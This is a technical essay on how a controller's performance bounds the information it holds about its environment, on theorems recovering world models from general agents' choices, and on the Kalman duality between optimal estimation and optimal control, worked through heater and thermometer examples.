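An observer can also use the bound to infer how much information a controller's actions share with the state. If the controller removes more entropy than any blind controller could, the shared information must be at least the difference. A two-part 2025 exposition of the theorem applies this to the question of when a system's behaviour shows that it is modelling its surroundings. It compares earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs reduce noise without detecting it, whereas the headphones detect the noise and emit an inverted wave, so their output shares a great deal of information with the noise outside.

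The exposition also shows how far the inferred figure can fall below the true one. A computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the output is 00000. Otherwise, it is the computer's string. A player who sees the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the fifth reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. A player who sees no digits can reduce it by at most 1 bit, whatever the odds of each string. She reaches this open-loop maximum by entering 11111 when the computer is equally likely to have picked 11111 or 00000. An observer can conclude that the player who sees four digits has at least 5 − 2.83 − 1 = 1.17 bits of information, although she has 4.

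The observer can learn more by changing the test. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player always matches and removes all 4 bits, which shows that she has at least 3 bits of information. An observer may thus learn little about how much a controller knows from a single observation of good performance, and can learn more from varied starting conditions.

The same construction gives a useless result if the controller is scored by expected utility, even though few people want steadiness for its own sake. The average gain in utility is a weighted average over pairs of a starting state and an action, so it can't exceed the largest gain for any single pair. A blind controller achieves that largest gain by starting in the best state and taking the best action, so information never raises the average gain above the open-loop maximum. Information still helps a controller whose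 starting distribution is fixed, but this measure does not capture that benefit.

### How many bits of optimization one bit of observation unlocks

Wentworth, who repaired the Conant–Ashby theorem, posed a similar question with a different measure. He conjectured that observing n extra bits lets a system perform at most n extra bits of optimization. In his set-up, the system receives a randomly chosen goal and picks an action that can depend on the goal and on what it observes. The number of bits of optimization is the mutual information between the goal and the outcome, which is how much someone could learn about the goal from the outcome alone.

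The leave-or-flip example fits the conjecture. Without a sensor, the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal odds whatever the goal was. With a perfect sensor, the system can produce whichever outcome is requested, so one bit of observation allows one bit of optimization. A controller that always presses the reset button removes one bit by Touchette and Lloyd's measure but scores zero by Wentworth's, because the outcome is always 0 and so carries no information about the goal. To score above zero by Wentworth's measure without a sensor, the system has to press the button for some goals and not for others. This achieves at most 0.32 bits, because the outcome is still random whenever the system doesn't press the button.

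A counterexample in the discussion that followed refuted the conjecture. Suppose a channel can carry a million-bit message but passes it on only if the sender also enters a random 50-bit password. A sender who doesn't know the password gets through about once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, which averages roughly a billionth of a bit per attempt. A sender who has observed the password can transmit all million bits. Wentworth said that earlier attempts by another participant, Yair Halberstadt, led him to this example.

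A smaller counterexample needs only one bit of observation. A channel is equally likely to transmit only even numbers or only odd ones, and it outputs 0 for any other input. A sender who knows which kind gets through can convey nearly twice as much information as one who doesn't.

The discussion did not settle how much optimization one bit of information can add. Wentworth guessed that it could roughly double the optimization, plus a small amount to cover cases like leave-or-flip, where the optimization without the bit is zero. A rough argument supports him: a sender who can't see a fair bit can guess it and be right half the time, so they should achieve about half of what an informed sender can. Another participant saw no reason to expect any fixed cap, and nobody in the discussion proved one.

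The password example is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. Suppose the correct password erases a million random bits from a memory. The open-loop maximum includes the case in which the password is certain from the start, where a blind controller that always enters it removes all million bits. The open-loop term therefore already includes the million bits, and the 50 bits of observation add at most 50 more. Wentworth's comparison keeps the password random for both senders, so he attributes the whole difference to the observation. His comparison is more relevant to a designer deciding whether to pay for a sensor, since the designer can't choose the starting distribution.

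### Knowledge the bound does not count

The mutual information in the bound, I(S; A), measures the correlation between the action and the current state. It doesn't measure knowledge of what the actions do. Suppose somebody disconnects the "flip" button. The controller still reads the state perfectly and presses "flip" whenever it reads 1, so its action still shares 1 bit with the state, but it now removes no entropy because the transition probabilities have changed. The rule "leave at 0, flip at 1" was a good one because whoever chose it knew what the buttons did, and I(S; A) doesn't include that knowledge.

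The 2025 exposition therefore describes mutual information as probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient. The claim of necessity applies only to performance beyond the open-loop maximum, since a controller that always resets needs no information about the current state.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, point out that Touchette and Lloyd consider only the reduction of entropy over a single step. Harwood and colleagues instead measure how much an optimal policy reveals about the transition probabilities to someone who initially considers every set of transition probabilities equally likely. For n states and m actions, it reveals n log₂ m bits. With two states and two actions, there are four possible policies, so learning which one is best for a given reward provides 2 bits of information about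 what the actions do.

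## Recovering a model of action effects from an agent's choices

Two bits are too few to determine the transition probabilities, but that count is for an agent with a single reward. An agent that accepts many goals makes a choice for each, and together these choices can reveal far more. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that every transition probability in the environment can be recovered, to within a known error, from the choices of a capable enough agent.

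Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. The theorem covers the remaining, less well-known case, in which an observer derives the world model from the policy and the goals.

### Goals made of steps

The environment in the theorem has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can reach any state from any other through some series of actions. The agent observes the state exactly, and its policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action.

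The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is several of these in a fixed order, and its *depth* n is the number of sub-goals. A composite goal is a set of alternatives, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, the robot does better by looking for the engineer.

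Real agents are not perfect at such goals, so the theorem allows a *failure rate* δ. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy succeeds)

If the best possible policy succeeds 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time. This condition concerns only the agent's results, regardless of how it was built or whether its preferences are consistent.

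The policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An observer calculates P̂ by giving the agent a series of goals and noting its first action for each. The agent doesn't have to report P̂ or store it anywhere.

### A question with two sides

Suppose a room is either cold or comfortable, and an hour of heating makes a cold room comfortable with probability 0.3. The observer wants to learn this number from the heating controller, and counts each hour of heating that starts in a cold room as one try. For some number k, the controller's goal is either to switch the heater on now and then have at most k of the next 100 tries succeed, or to leave the heater off now and then have more than k of them succeed.

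The controller's first action commits it to one side. After that, it can only let the room go cold again and make the next try. It can't influence the count, because each try succeeds with probability 0.3 whatever happens between tries. The only decision that matters is which side to choose, and the more likely side depends on that probability.

The chance of at most 29 successes in 100 tries is 0.46, and the chance of at most 30 is 0.55. A perfect controller therefore picks "more than k" for every k up to 29 and "at most k" from 30 onward. The observer raises k from 0, sees the controller switch sides at 30, and estimates 30/100 = 0.30. (The published algorithm subtracts half a success first, which gives 0.295.)

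An imperfect controller can switch slightly early or late, since near the switch the two sides are about equally likely and the worse one costs little. With δ = 0.2 it may already pick "at most 29", because 0.46 is more than 80% of 0.54. It can't pick "at most 28", which has a chance of 0.38 against 0.62. The same arithmetic for other failure rates gives:

| Failure rate δ | Where the controller can first switch | Error the theorem allows after 100 tries |
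|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.046 |
| 0.2 | 29 to 31 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 28 to 32 | 0.065 |
| 0.9 | 24 to 36 | 0.145 |

The last row is surprising because the probability can be recovered to within 0.06 from the choices of a controller that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate. The theorem allows much larger errors than this because its proof relies on an inequality that holds for any distribution with the same mean and variance. For small δ and large n, Richens and colleagues derive a sharper result in which the error shrinks as δ/√n + 1/n.

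Depth is easy to confuse with the number of tries. Each try uses two sub-goals, one for heating a cold room and one for what follows, and the first action adds another, so a hundred tries make a goal of depth 201. A goal of depth 100 has room for only 49 tries, and the formula then allows an error of 0.065 when δ = 0. Later papers use n for the number of tries, so their bounds can look better or worse than this one by a factor of about √2 only because the notation differs.

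The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the heater worked only once in a thousand hours, the allowed error at depth 100 would be about 0.0045, more than four times the 0.001 probability of success, so a controller could treat success as impossible and still meet the condition.

### Why immediate goals reveal so little

Suppose that all the controller's goals concern the next hour, such as "make the room comfortable by then". It should switch the heater on if heating gives at least as good a chance of success as not heating. It would make the same choice whether the two chances were 0.3 and 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, or equal. Richens and colleagues prove that even with a perfect policy for all goals of this kind, each transition probability, taken on its own, could be anything from 0 to 1.

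The choices reveal which action is at least as likely to produce the desired result, but not the probabilities themselves. The thermostat's rule similarly depends on the direction of the heater's effect but not on its size. Recovering a probability requires a goal that makes the agent compare it with a number, as the goal about 100 tries does through k.

### A test on agents that already had models

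Richens and colleagues tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each record length, then queried the agents with a simplified version of the algorithm.

Agents with more training could handle deeper goals. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly as one over the square root of the goal depth an agent could handle with an average failure rate of 0.04. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, but a low average failure rate was apparently enough for the error to fall this way.

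The test, however, used only agents with explicit models. Each agent estimated transition probabilities from its training record and planned with them, while the algorithm had access only to the agents' policies. The experiment therefore shows that extraction works, but leaves open what it would find in an agent built without a model. For agents with 10,000 steps of training, the error falls from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, then levels off at 0.031 for deeper goals. The remaining error is presumably the agents' own error about the environment, as expected if the algorithm is recovering their models.

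Richens and colleagues make the related theoretical argument that the same algorithm returns an agent's own model, whether or not that model is accurate, if an observer assumes only that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to it.

A controller that switches sides at 60 might be a bad controller for this heater, or a good one for a heater that works 60% of the time. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that this ambiguity is general. For any set of goals at which an agent performs badly, they construct false transition probabilities under which the same policy would perform well. Choices alone therefore can't show whether the recovered model is true. Richens and colleagues' theorem yields the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, which somebody has to check separately.

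### How competent the agent has to be

Lu and colleagues also think the theorem assumes too much competence. They consider deterministic agents that choose from the current state and the goal alone. If such an agent is imperfect, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which it does worse than that rate allows, because small weaknesses compound. For example, if a goal required completing a step 50 times in a row, an agent that completes that step 90% as often as the best policy would succeed only about half a percent as often.

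This objection is less damaging than it looks, because the proof by Richens and colleagues needs the agent to be competent only at the n or so goals that the observer actually uses. Lu and colleagues build on the same idea and certify one transition at a time. Their method asks the agent to choose between "exactly r successes" and "exactly r + 1", and accepts a transition only if the true probability is consistent with the agent's choices. For accepted transitions with δ below 1/2, the error is at most

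1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

If n counts tries, as their algorithm suggests, this bound is tighter than the earlier one for moderate n. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, it allows an error of 0.032 after 100 tries, compared with 0.048 under the earlier bound. After 1,000 tries it is looser, at 0.027 against 0.015, because its δ term doesn't shrink. Lu and colleagues report a larger advantage at n = 100, 0.67% against 5.31%, but they seem to have put their number of tries into a formula that takes depth. Counting tries in both would reduce the 5.31% to about 3.7%.

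The certification needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, as an input, so an observer who can run it doesn't need to recover that probability from the agent's choices. The method is more useful for finding which parts of an environment an agent handles well. In a simulated maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops.

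The goals are also unwieldy, since the goal about 100 tries, written out in full, lists every possible sequence of successes and failures, about 10³⁰ in all. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) needs only two alternatives per goal, r successes in a row or s failures in a row. With the old heater, one success has probability 0.3, three failures in a row have probability 0.34, and four have 0.24. A perfect controller therefore prefers three failures to one success, and one success to four failures. These two choices place the heater's probability of success between 0.276 and 0.318. With runs of up to n, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, even for imperfect agents with δ below 1/2. The earlier bound shrinks only as 1/√n when δ is fixed.

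This simplicity makes the controller's competence harder to check. To narrow the range to between 0.297 and 0.302, the observer has to ask whether the controller prefers 29 successes in a row to 100 failures in a row, and then ask the same about 30 successes. A run of 100 failures has a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁶. Nobody could confirm by trial that a controller achieves such goals nearly as often as possible, so the observer would have to assume that it does. In the goal about 100 tries, one of the two alternatives always has at least an even chance, so the controller's success rate is easy to measure.

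### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes also removes two of the original assumptions. Many agents choose partly at random, but this lets them avoid learning what their actions do only if a high failure rate is acceptable. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the two sides of the 100-try goal succeeds half the time whatever k is. Even if the best policy always succeeds, this agent's failure rate is at most 1/2, and an observer learns nothing from its choices. For any δ below 1/2, an observer can still estimate the probability by finding the k at which the agent starts to favour the other side. The guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents. For P = 0.3, δ = 0 and 100 tries, it allows an error of 0.069 instead of 0.046.

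The result also holds when the agent can't observe the state. If a controller without a thermometer keeps switching the heater on and off at random, it will eventually have made 100 tries in a cold room, although it can't tell when. It needs the 0.3 only to choose its first action. In the terms of the first section, this controller has a world model but no useful state estimate.

Cifuentes admits that the result is counterintuitive and attributes it to how the goals are defined. The goals refer to the true state of the room, so the controller can achieve one without ever knowing that it has, and they have no deadline. The result might fail if there were a penalty for delay. It does fail for goals about observations, such as "make the thermometer read 20", if every state produces the same observation. The best policy for such goals then doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody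 can recover them from it. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover in less extreme cases.

### Agents that adapt to changes

In all of these results, the environment stays the same and only the goals vary. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves an earlier theorem about an agent with one fixed goal whose environment is changed by interventions. The agent is told what the intervention was and then makes a single decision. Interventions can, for example, set a variable to a value, shift it by a fixed amount, or do either with some probability. If the agent decides optimally after every such intervention, an observer can work out which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, for everything that affects the outcome.

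The observer again looks for the point at which the decision changes. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take a jumper to a room that is cold with probability 0.3, and she wants the jumper only if the room is cold. The observer announces that with probability q he will open a window, which is certain to make the room cold. The chance of a cold room is then q + (1 − q) × 0.3, which reaches one half at q = 0.286. If she starts taking the jumper at that value of q, he can solve the equation backward to recover the 0.3.

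Her decisions also reveal the direction of causation. In the first section's example, a reading of "warm" made a warm room 90% likely, but only 50% likely if somebody had set the reading with a match. If she leaves the jumper at home whenever the probability of a warm room is above 0.7, she leaves it after an ordinary reading and takes it when she hears about the match. If she had believed that the reading controls the temperature, she would have left it at home both times. Records of temperatures and readings alone could not have identified the direction, because the same joint probabilities fit both directions.

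The result holds approximately for imperfect agents. When an agent falls only slightly short of optimal performance, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall, though the model may miss weak causal links. The result can fail in finely tuned environments, for example if a variable affects only the spread of the outcomes and not their average. The converse is also true: an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good decisions after such interventions.

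Richens and colleagues explain in the later paper that adapting to changes requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose the state includes the room's temperature and the thermometer's reading. The transition probabilities give the chance of each combination at the next step, which is enough to plan for any goal in the unchanged room. But they don't show whether the temperature determines the reading or the reading determines the temperature within a single step. An agent that can also adapt to a disturbance, such as somebody lighting a match, must have this information, even though no set of goals in the undisturbed room would require it.

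The 2024 theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, as when someone decides whether to take a jumper. It therefore doesn't cover a heating controller, whose decisions change the room's temperature. Richens and Everitt expected that the theorem could be extended, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with a 2025 extension to sequences of decisions that affect the outcome through the environment. The agent must still cope with interventions on every variable, which is a demanding requirement.

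### Containing a model and using one

The theorems in this section all show that a procedure can take a policy and return a model, so the policy contains the information in the model. A printed tide table contains the length of the lunar day in the same way. Anyone can work it out from the times of high water, though the table itself doesn't represent the moon or calculate anything.

The controller with the old heater could meet the condition for the 100-try goals by storing the number 30 and comparing k with it, or by storing a list of first actions, one for each k. Either would let an observer recover the 0.3, although the controller never computes a probability or predicts what the heater will do. Richens and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that the policy encodes a world model. They make no claim about whether the agent plans with it or what the agent knows.

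Their result is still stronger than the earlier theorems about regulators. Conant and Ashby's definition of a model allows a constant output. In Virgo and colleagues' theorem, the figures for the thermostat's room come from the observer's description of it, whereas here the 0.3 comes from the controller's own choices. If somebody replaced the heater with one that works 60% of the time, a controller that still switched at 30 would no longer meet the condition.

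The theorem applies only to agents that accept many goals. A thermostat has one, so an observer can't vary the goal and watch for a switch in its choices. Brooks's objection that a robot can do without a model therefore still holds for single-task machines, but Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". Whether this follows depends on what "model-free" means. Engineers usually apply the term to training methods that never estimate transition probabilities explicitly, and such a method might well produce a policy that satisfies the theorem. The theorem does rule out a general agent that never learns what its actions do. The paper appeared in the conference proceedings as *General agents need world models*, but the word "contain" in the other version's title describes the proof better.

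The proofs don't require the information to be stored in a separate part of the agent. Zhu describes systems that learn one joint distribution over actions and future observations. A policy and a predictor are different conditional probabilities derived from that distribution, and the same network can compute both. So an agent that predicts the results of its actions might still have no component that an engineer could remove and call the model.

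To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to examine the agent's internals. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had an internal representation of the board, and when the experimenters altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match. This is good evidence that the network uses its representation, but that representation estimates the board's current state, not the effects of actions. Examining internals can also reveal knowledge that is not apparent from behaviour, because an agent with an accurate model might plan so badly that its choices reveal little about the model.

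The theorems also make the observer's task easier by giving the agent an explicit label for the current goal or intervention, which the observer can vary to see how the agent's choices change. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* removes the label, so the agent has to work out its situation from experience. Any information about the world must then be in the agent's memory, which brings the problem closer to Wentworth's question of what a regulator has to store.

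## Why optimal estimation and optimal control share one equation

An agent that has to work out its situation from experience must estimate the state and act on that estimate. For the noisy room from the first section, the same equation gives the best way to do each task, even though the two look quite different.

The room's deviation from its target temperature, s, follows s′ = s + a + w, where a is the controller's action and w is the effect of draughts. The thermometer reads o = s + v, where v is its error. Both w and v have variance 1. The *Kalman filter* estimates s from the readings so far with the smallest expected squared error. The *linear-quadratic regulator* chooses a when s is known exactly. It minimizes the expected total of s² + a² over all the hours, which gives discomfort and effort equal weight.

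### One hour of each

Suppose that the filter's estimate has variance P just before a reading. The filter moves the estimate a fraction k of the way toward the reading. A fraction 1 − k of the old error remains and a fraction k of the thermometer's error comes in, so the new variance is

(1 − k)²P + k²

Now suppose that a deviation of s degrees at the start of the next hour will cost Ps² from then on. In the current hour, the regulator removes a fraction k of the deviation. The effort costs k²s², and the part that remains will cost (1 − k)²Ps² later. Per squared degree, the total is

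(1 − k)²P + k²

The two expressions are identical. The best k is therefore the same for both, P/(P + 1), and the minimum also happens to be P/(P + 1). To get to the next step, each calculation adds 1. For the filter, this is the variance that an hour of draughts adds before the next reading. For the regulator, it is the discomfort of the current hour. Both follow the rule

new P = 1 + P/(P + 1)

which is a simple case of the *Riccati equation*. (Draughts also raise the regulator's expected cost, but by an amount that doesn't depend on its action, so they have no effect on k.)

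Both calculations can start from P = 1. For the filter, this means somebody knew the exact temperature an hour before the first reading. For the regulator, it means that only the current discomfort counts in the final hour, since any effort would take effect too late.

| Step | P | k | For the filter | For the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | first reading | one hour before the end |
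| 2 | 3/2 | 3/5 | second reading | two hours before the end |
| 3 | 8/5 | 8/13 | third reading | three hours before the end |
| 4 | 21/13 | 21/34 | fourth reading | four hours before the end |
| Limit | 1.618 | 0.618 | after many readings | long before the end |

In the limit, P no longer changes, so P = 1 + P/(P + 1). Multiplying by P + 1 gives P² = P + 1, whose positive solution is the golden ratio, about 1.618. The fraction k is then P/(P + 1) = P/P² = 1/P, or about 0.618. A filter that has run for a long time moves its estimate 62% of the way toward each reading, and a regulator with a long time left to run removes 62% of each deviation. Each hour therefore leaves 38% of the error from a bad initial guess, or 38% of a cold room's deviation from its target, and after five hours less than 1% of either remains.

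The match doesn't depend on setting everything to 1. If the thermometer's errors have variance 4, P settles at 2.56 and k at 0.39, with k lower because the estimate should rely less on a worse thermometer. A regulator whose effort has weight 4 has the same two values. But if effort in the room with the bad thermometer has weight 1, that room's regulator still uses 0.618. The filter therefore matches the regulator for a different room, where effort has four times the weight.

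### The general dictionary

With several temperatures to track, the numbers become matrices. Doya (2021), in *Canonical Cortical Circuits and the Duality of Bayesian Inference and Optimal Control*, gives both equations in this form:

Filter: next P = S + APAᵀ − APCᵀ(U + CPCᵀ)⁻¹CPAᵀ

Regulator: earlier P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

A describes how the state at one hour affects the state an hour later, B how the actions enter the state, and C how the state appears in the readings. The superscript T marks the transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns. With every matrix equal to 1, both right-hand sides become 1 + P − P²/(P + 1), which is the rule above in another form. (Doya's text describes the filter's P as the variance after a reading, but the equation holds for the variance before it. In the room, the variance after a reading settles at 0.618, which doesn't satisfy the equation.)

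| Filter | Regulator |
|---|---|
| P: uncertainty before the reading | P: cost still to come, per squared degree |
| A: how the state develops | transpose of A |
| C: what the sensors pick up | transpose of B: what the actions push |
| S: variance of the draughts | Q: weight on discomfort |
| U: variance of the thermometer errors | R: weight on effort |
| runs forward from the first hour | runs backward from the last hour |

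Kim and Mehta quote Kalman's three-step recipe: transpose the matrix that moves the state forward, exchange the constraints on inputs and outputs, and reverse the direction of time.

Transposing A reverses the direction of every influence. Suppose the state consists of the temperatures of the heater's metal and the room, and the metal warms the room but the room has no noticeable effect on the metal. In the transposed system, the "room" variable affects the "metal" variable, but not the reverse. A thermometer in the real room becomes an input that acts on the "room" variable. The transposed system is only a set of equations and doesn't describe a heater that exists.

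*Duality Between Estimation and Control* (1972) extends the translation to systems with time delays, such as a radiator whose hot water takes ten minutes to arrive.

### What sensors can't see and inputs can't move

In *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, Kalman asked what kind of information, and how much of it, a desired type of control requires. This was four decades before Touchette and Lloyd measured information in bits. He answered with two properties that a system either has or lacks. A system is *controllable* if, from any starting state, some series of inputs brings it to its target in a finite time. It is *observable* if its outputs are enough to reconstruct its state.

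One of Kalman's examples has two identical subsystems with a single input. These could be two identical rooms with one switch for both heaters. The switch can change the sum of the two temperatures but not the difference, which shrinks only as fast as the rooms lose heat on their own. Kalman warns that the usual engineering calculation would cancel a common factor and treat the pair as one system, which hides the fact that the input cannot control the difference.

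The dual of this house has two identical rooms and one instrument that shows the sum of their temperatures. If one room is a degree too warm and the other a degree too cold, the instrument reads zero, and further readings don't reveal the difference. In general, a linear system is observable exactly when its dual is controllable. Kim and Mehta derive this from the basic linear algebra fact that the starting states that don't affect the readings are exactly those perpendicular to every state the dual system's inputs can reach. Here the undetectable state is (1, −1), and the dual input can reach only equal pairs such as (1, 1). The two are perpendicular because 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0.

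Both properties affect the Riccati equation. In the one-room example, removing the thermometer makes k zero, and the filter's variance grows by 1 every hour without limit. Removing the heater also makes k zero, and the cost of a one-degree deviation grows by 1 for every hour that remains.

### The control problem inside a filter

The filter's task can be restated as a control problem, so the matching equations are more than a coincidence of algebra. Kalman later wrote that he first noticed the duality while solving the filtering problem.

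Suppose the heater is off. At noon, somebody guesses the room's deviation, and the guess has variance 1. The thermometer gives a reading at noon and another at one o'clock, and the task is to estimate the deviation at two. Applying the first two fractions in the table, 1/2 and then 3/5, gives

estimate = 0.2 × guess + 0.2 × noon reading + 0.6 × one o'clock reading

The dual problem treats the weights on the readings as control inputs. Its state, y, is the share of the estimate that no reading has yet supplied. The problem starts at two o'clock with y = 1 and runs backward. The one o'clock reading supplies 0.6, which leaves y = 0.4. The noon reading supplies 0.2, which leaves 0.2 for the guess. The aim is to bring y toward zero cheaply. Leaving y large exposes the estimate to draughts and to the error in the guess, while giving weight to a reading lets in the thermometer's error:

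| Source of error | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|
| Draughts between one and two | 1² = 1 |
| Draughts between noon and one | 0.4² = 0.16 |
| Error in the guess | 0.2² = 0.04 |
| Thermometer error at one | 0.6² = 0.36 |
| Thermometer error at noon | 0.2² = 0.04 |
| Total | 1.60 |

The total is 8/5, the same value as in the third row of the earlier table. The cost of the control problem equals the estimator's mean squared error whether the weights are good or bad. If the two readings each had a weight of one half and the guess had none, the cost and the error would both be 1.75. Finding the lowest-cost control and finding the best estimator are therefore the same minimization problem.

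Solving this control problem doesn't affect the room. Its inputs are weights in a formula, it runs backward in time from two o'clock to noon, and it doesn't include the heater. Someone could even solve it a week earlier, because the best weights don't depend on the thermometer readings. A weather station on an uninhabited island can run a Kalman filter for years, and so solve a long series of such control problems, without influencing the weather. The shared equation doesn't make the station an agent, and it doesn't give a regulator beliefs either, since a regulator that sees the state exactly has nothing to infer.

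A controller for the noisy room needs both calculations, one to estimate the deviation and one to decide how much of it to remove. The separation principle settles whether the controller can simply multiply the filter's estimate by the regulator's fraction.

The duality suggests that one kind of hardware could do both estimation and control. The rear half of the cerebral cortex mostly handles perception and the front half mostly handles movement, planning and decisions, yet both have the same six-layer architecture. Doya proposes that the two halves run dual computations on the same type of circuit. He calls the hypothesis "overreaching", though worth testing. The reversal of time is an obvious difficulty, and he lists among the open questions how the brain could carry out the backward computation in real time.

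### Beyond linear systems and Gaussian noise

The weights can be fixed in advance only because the room is linear and its noise is Gaussian. Suppose instead that the hidden state is whether a window is open, and the evidence is a noisy recording of the street. If the probability that the window is open is already 0.99, another moment of sound should hardly change it, but the same sound should change it a lot if the probability is 0.5. The best weight on new evidence therefore depends on the evidence so far. This is a *hidden Markov model*, in which the hidden state changes at random with probabilities that depend only on its current value. *An Approach to Duality in Nonlinear Filtering* (Kim, Taghvaei and colleagues, 2018) points out that weights fixed in advance generally give a suboptimal estimate for such models.

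Engineers already had another way to turn estimation into control, which Kim and Mehta call *minimum energy duality*. This method finds the starting state and draughts that best explain the readings, penalizing unlikely draughts and large thermometer errors. In the first section's one-hour example, the controller predicted a deviation of 0 with variance 2, then read 1.5 on a thermometer whose error had variance 1. Minimizing x²/2 + (1.5 − x)² gives x = 1, the same estimate as the Kalman filter's.

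This version runs forward in time and extends easily to nonlinear systems. Its inputs are draughts that might have occurred, so this control problem is also fictitious. But it finds the most likely history of the room, revising earlier estimates in the light of later readings, whereas a filter estimates only the present. According to Kim and Mehta, it also matches none of Kalman's three steps. If the room has no draughts, the problem has no inputs, and only the starting temperature remains to be chosen.

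Extending Kalman's duality to nonlinear systems took about sixty years. In 2008, Emanuel Todorov, who proposed a different duality, dismissed Kalman's as an artefact of the linear-Gaussian case, partly because a nonlinear system has no matrix to transpose. Kim and Mehta report in *Duality for Nonlinear Filtering II* (2022) that the extension was widely believed to be impossible.

They blame the direction of time instead of the missing transpose. The dual problem runs backward in time, so the value of y at one o'clock depends on the weights for everything that happens between one and two. If those weights depend on the evidence, y at one o'clock depends on evidence that hasn't arrived yet. But the weight at one o'clock may use only the evidence available by then. This isn't a problem in the linear-Gaussian case, because the weights there don't use the evidence. The 2018 paper kept an ordinary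 backward equation and had to allow inputs that depended on later observations, which required special definitions of the integrals.

The later solution uses a *backward stochastic differential equation*, which starts from a condition at the end but never uses information before it arrives. Coin tosses show how this is possible. Nobody knows after four tosses how many heads there will be in ten, but the expected number is known: the heads so far plus three. Each further toss moves this expectation up or down by one half. The equation similarly has two unknowns, a running value Y and a sensitivity V that records how much Y responds to each new piece of evidence. For a single stream of evidence, Kim and Mehta's dual system is

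−dYₜ(x) = [(𝒜Yₜ)(x) + h(x)(Uₜ + Vₜ(x))] dt − Vₜ(x) dZₜ, with Y_T(x) = F(x)

Here x is a possible hidden state, so Y is a list with one value for each state instead of the single number y. F is the quantity to estimate at the final time T, such as 1 if the window is open and 0 if it is closed. The term 𝒜Y describes the average effect of the state's own random changes, and h(x) is the average signal in state x. Z is the accumulated evidence, and U is the negative of the weight on that evidence.

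As in the room, the cost has three parts. The first covers the initial guess, and the second covers the observation noise and depends on (U + V)². The third replaces the term for the draughts. For the window, it is the switching rate multiplied by the squared difference between Y(open) and Y(closed). The total again equals the estimator's mean squared error for every permitted choice of weights, and the best choice gives exactly the posterior mean. In the linear-Gaussian case, V is zero and the problem reduces to the earlier dual problem.

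The theorem allows very general hidden states, but the evidence must be a function of the state plus Gaussian white noise independent of the state. The practical benefit is also smaller than in the linear case, where the same program can compute both regulators and filters. Kim and Mehta's dual is an unusual control problem for which the standard equation of optimal control is not available, and their formula for the best weight contains the posterior, which is what a filter is supposed to compute. They still derive the equation of the nonlinear filter from this formula.

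So far, the result has been more useful for analysing filters than for building them. It extends the link between observability and controllability to hidden Markov models, and Kim and Mehta use it to study when a filter recovers from a wrong initial guess. Recovery is easy to see in the room example, where 38% of the error remains after each reading. For hidden Markov models with finitely many states, Kim and Mehta report that a general answer came only in 2009.

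## When estimation and control cannot be designed separately

A controller for the noisy room can use the filter to estimate the deviation and then apply the regulator as if the estimate were correct. Far from the end of the run, it removes 0.618 of the estimated deviation each hour, the same fraction the regulator removes when the deviation is known exactly. According to the *separation principle*, no policy has a lower expected cost if the system is linear with known parameters, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic.

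### Why it works in the noisy room

The room follows s′ = s + a + w. Let ŝ be the estimate after the latest reading and e = s − ŝ its error. The controller knows its own action a, so it predicts that the next deviation will be ŝ + a. The error of this prediction is

(s + a + w) − (ŝ + a) = e + w

The action a cancels out of this error. The next reading shrinks the error by a fixed fraction and adds some thermometer error, and neither step depends on a. The error variance after a reading settles at 0.618 whether the heater runs at full power or stays off. The controller can't learn more by acting differently, so it has no reason to act for the sake of learning.

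The cost splits in the same way, because the expected value of s² is ŝ² plus the variance of the error. The action affects only ŝ², so the control problem is the regulator's problem with ŝ in place of s. With a perfect thermometer, the average cost of discomfort and effort is 1.618 per hour. With the noisy thermometer it is 2.236, and no policy can reduce the difference of 0.618. The two firms in the first section could therefore each build half of this controller without consulting the other, as long as the estimator receives a record of what the heater did.

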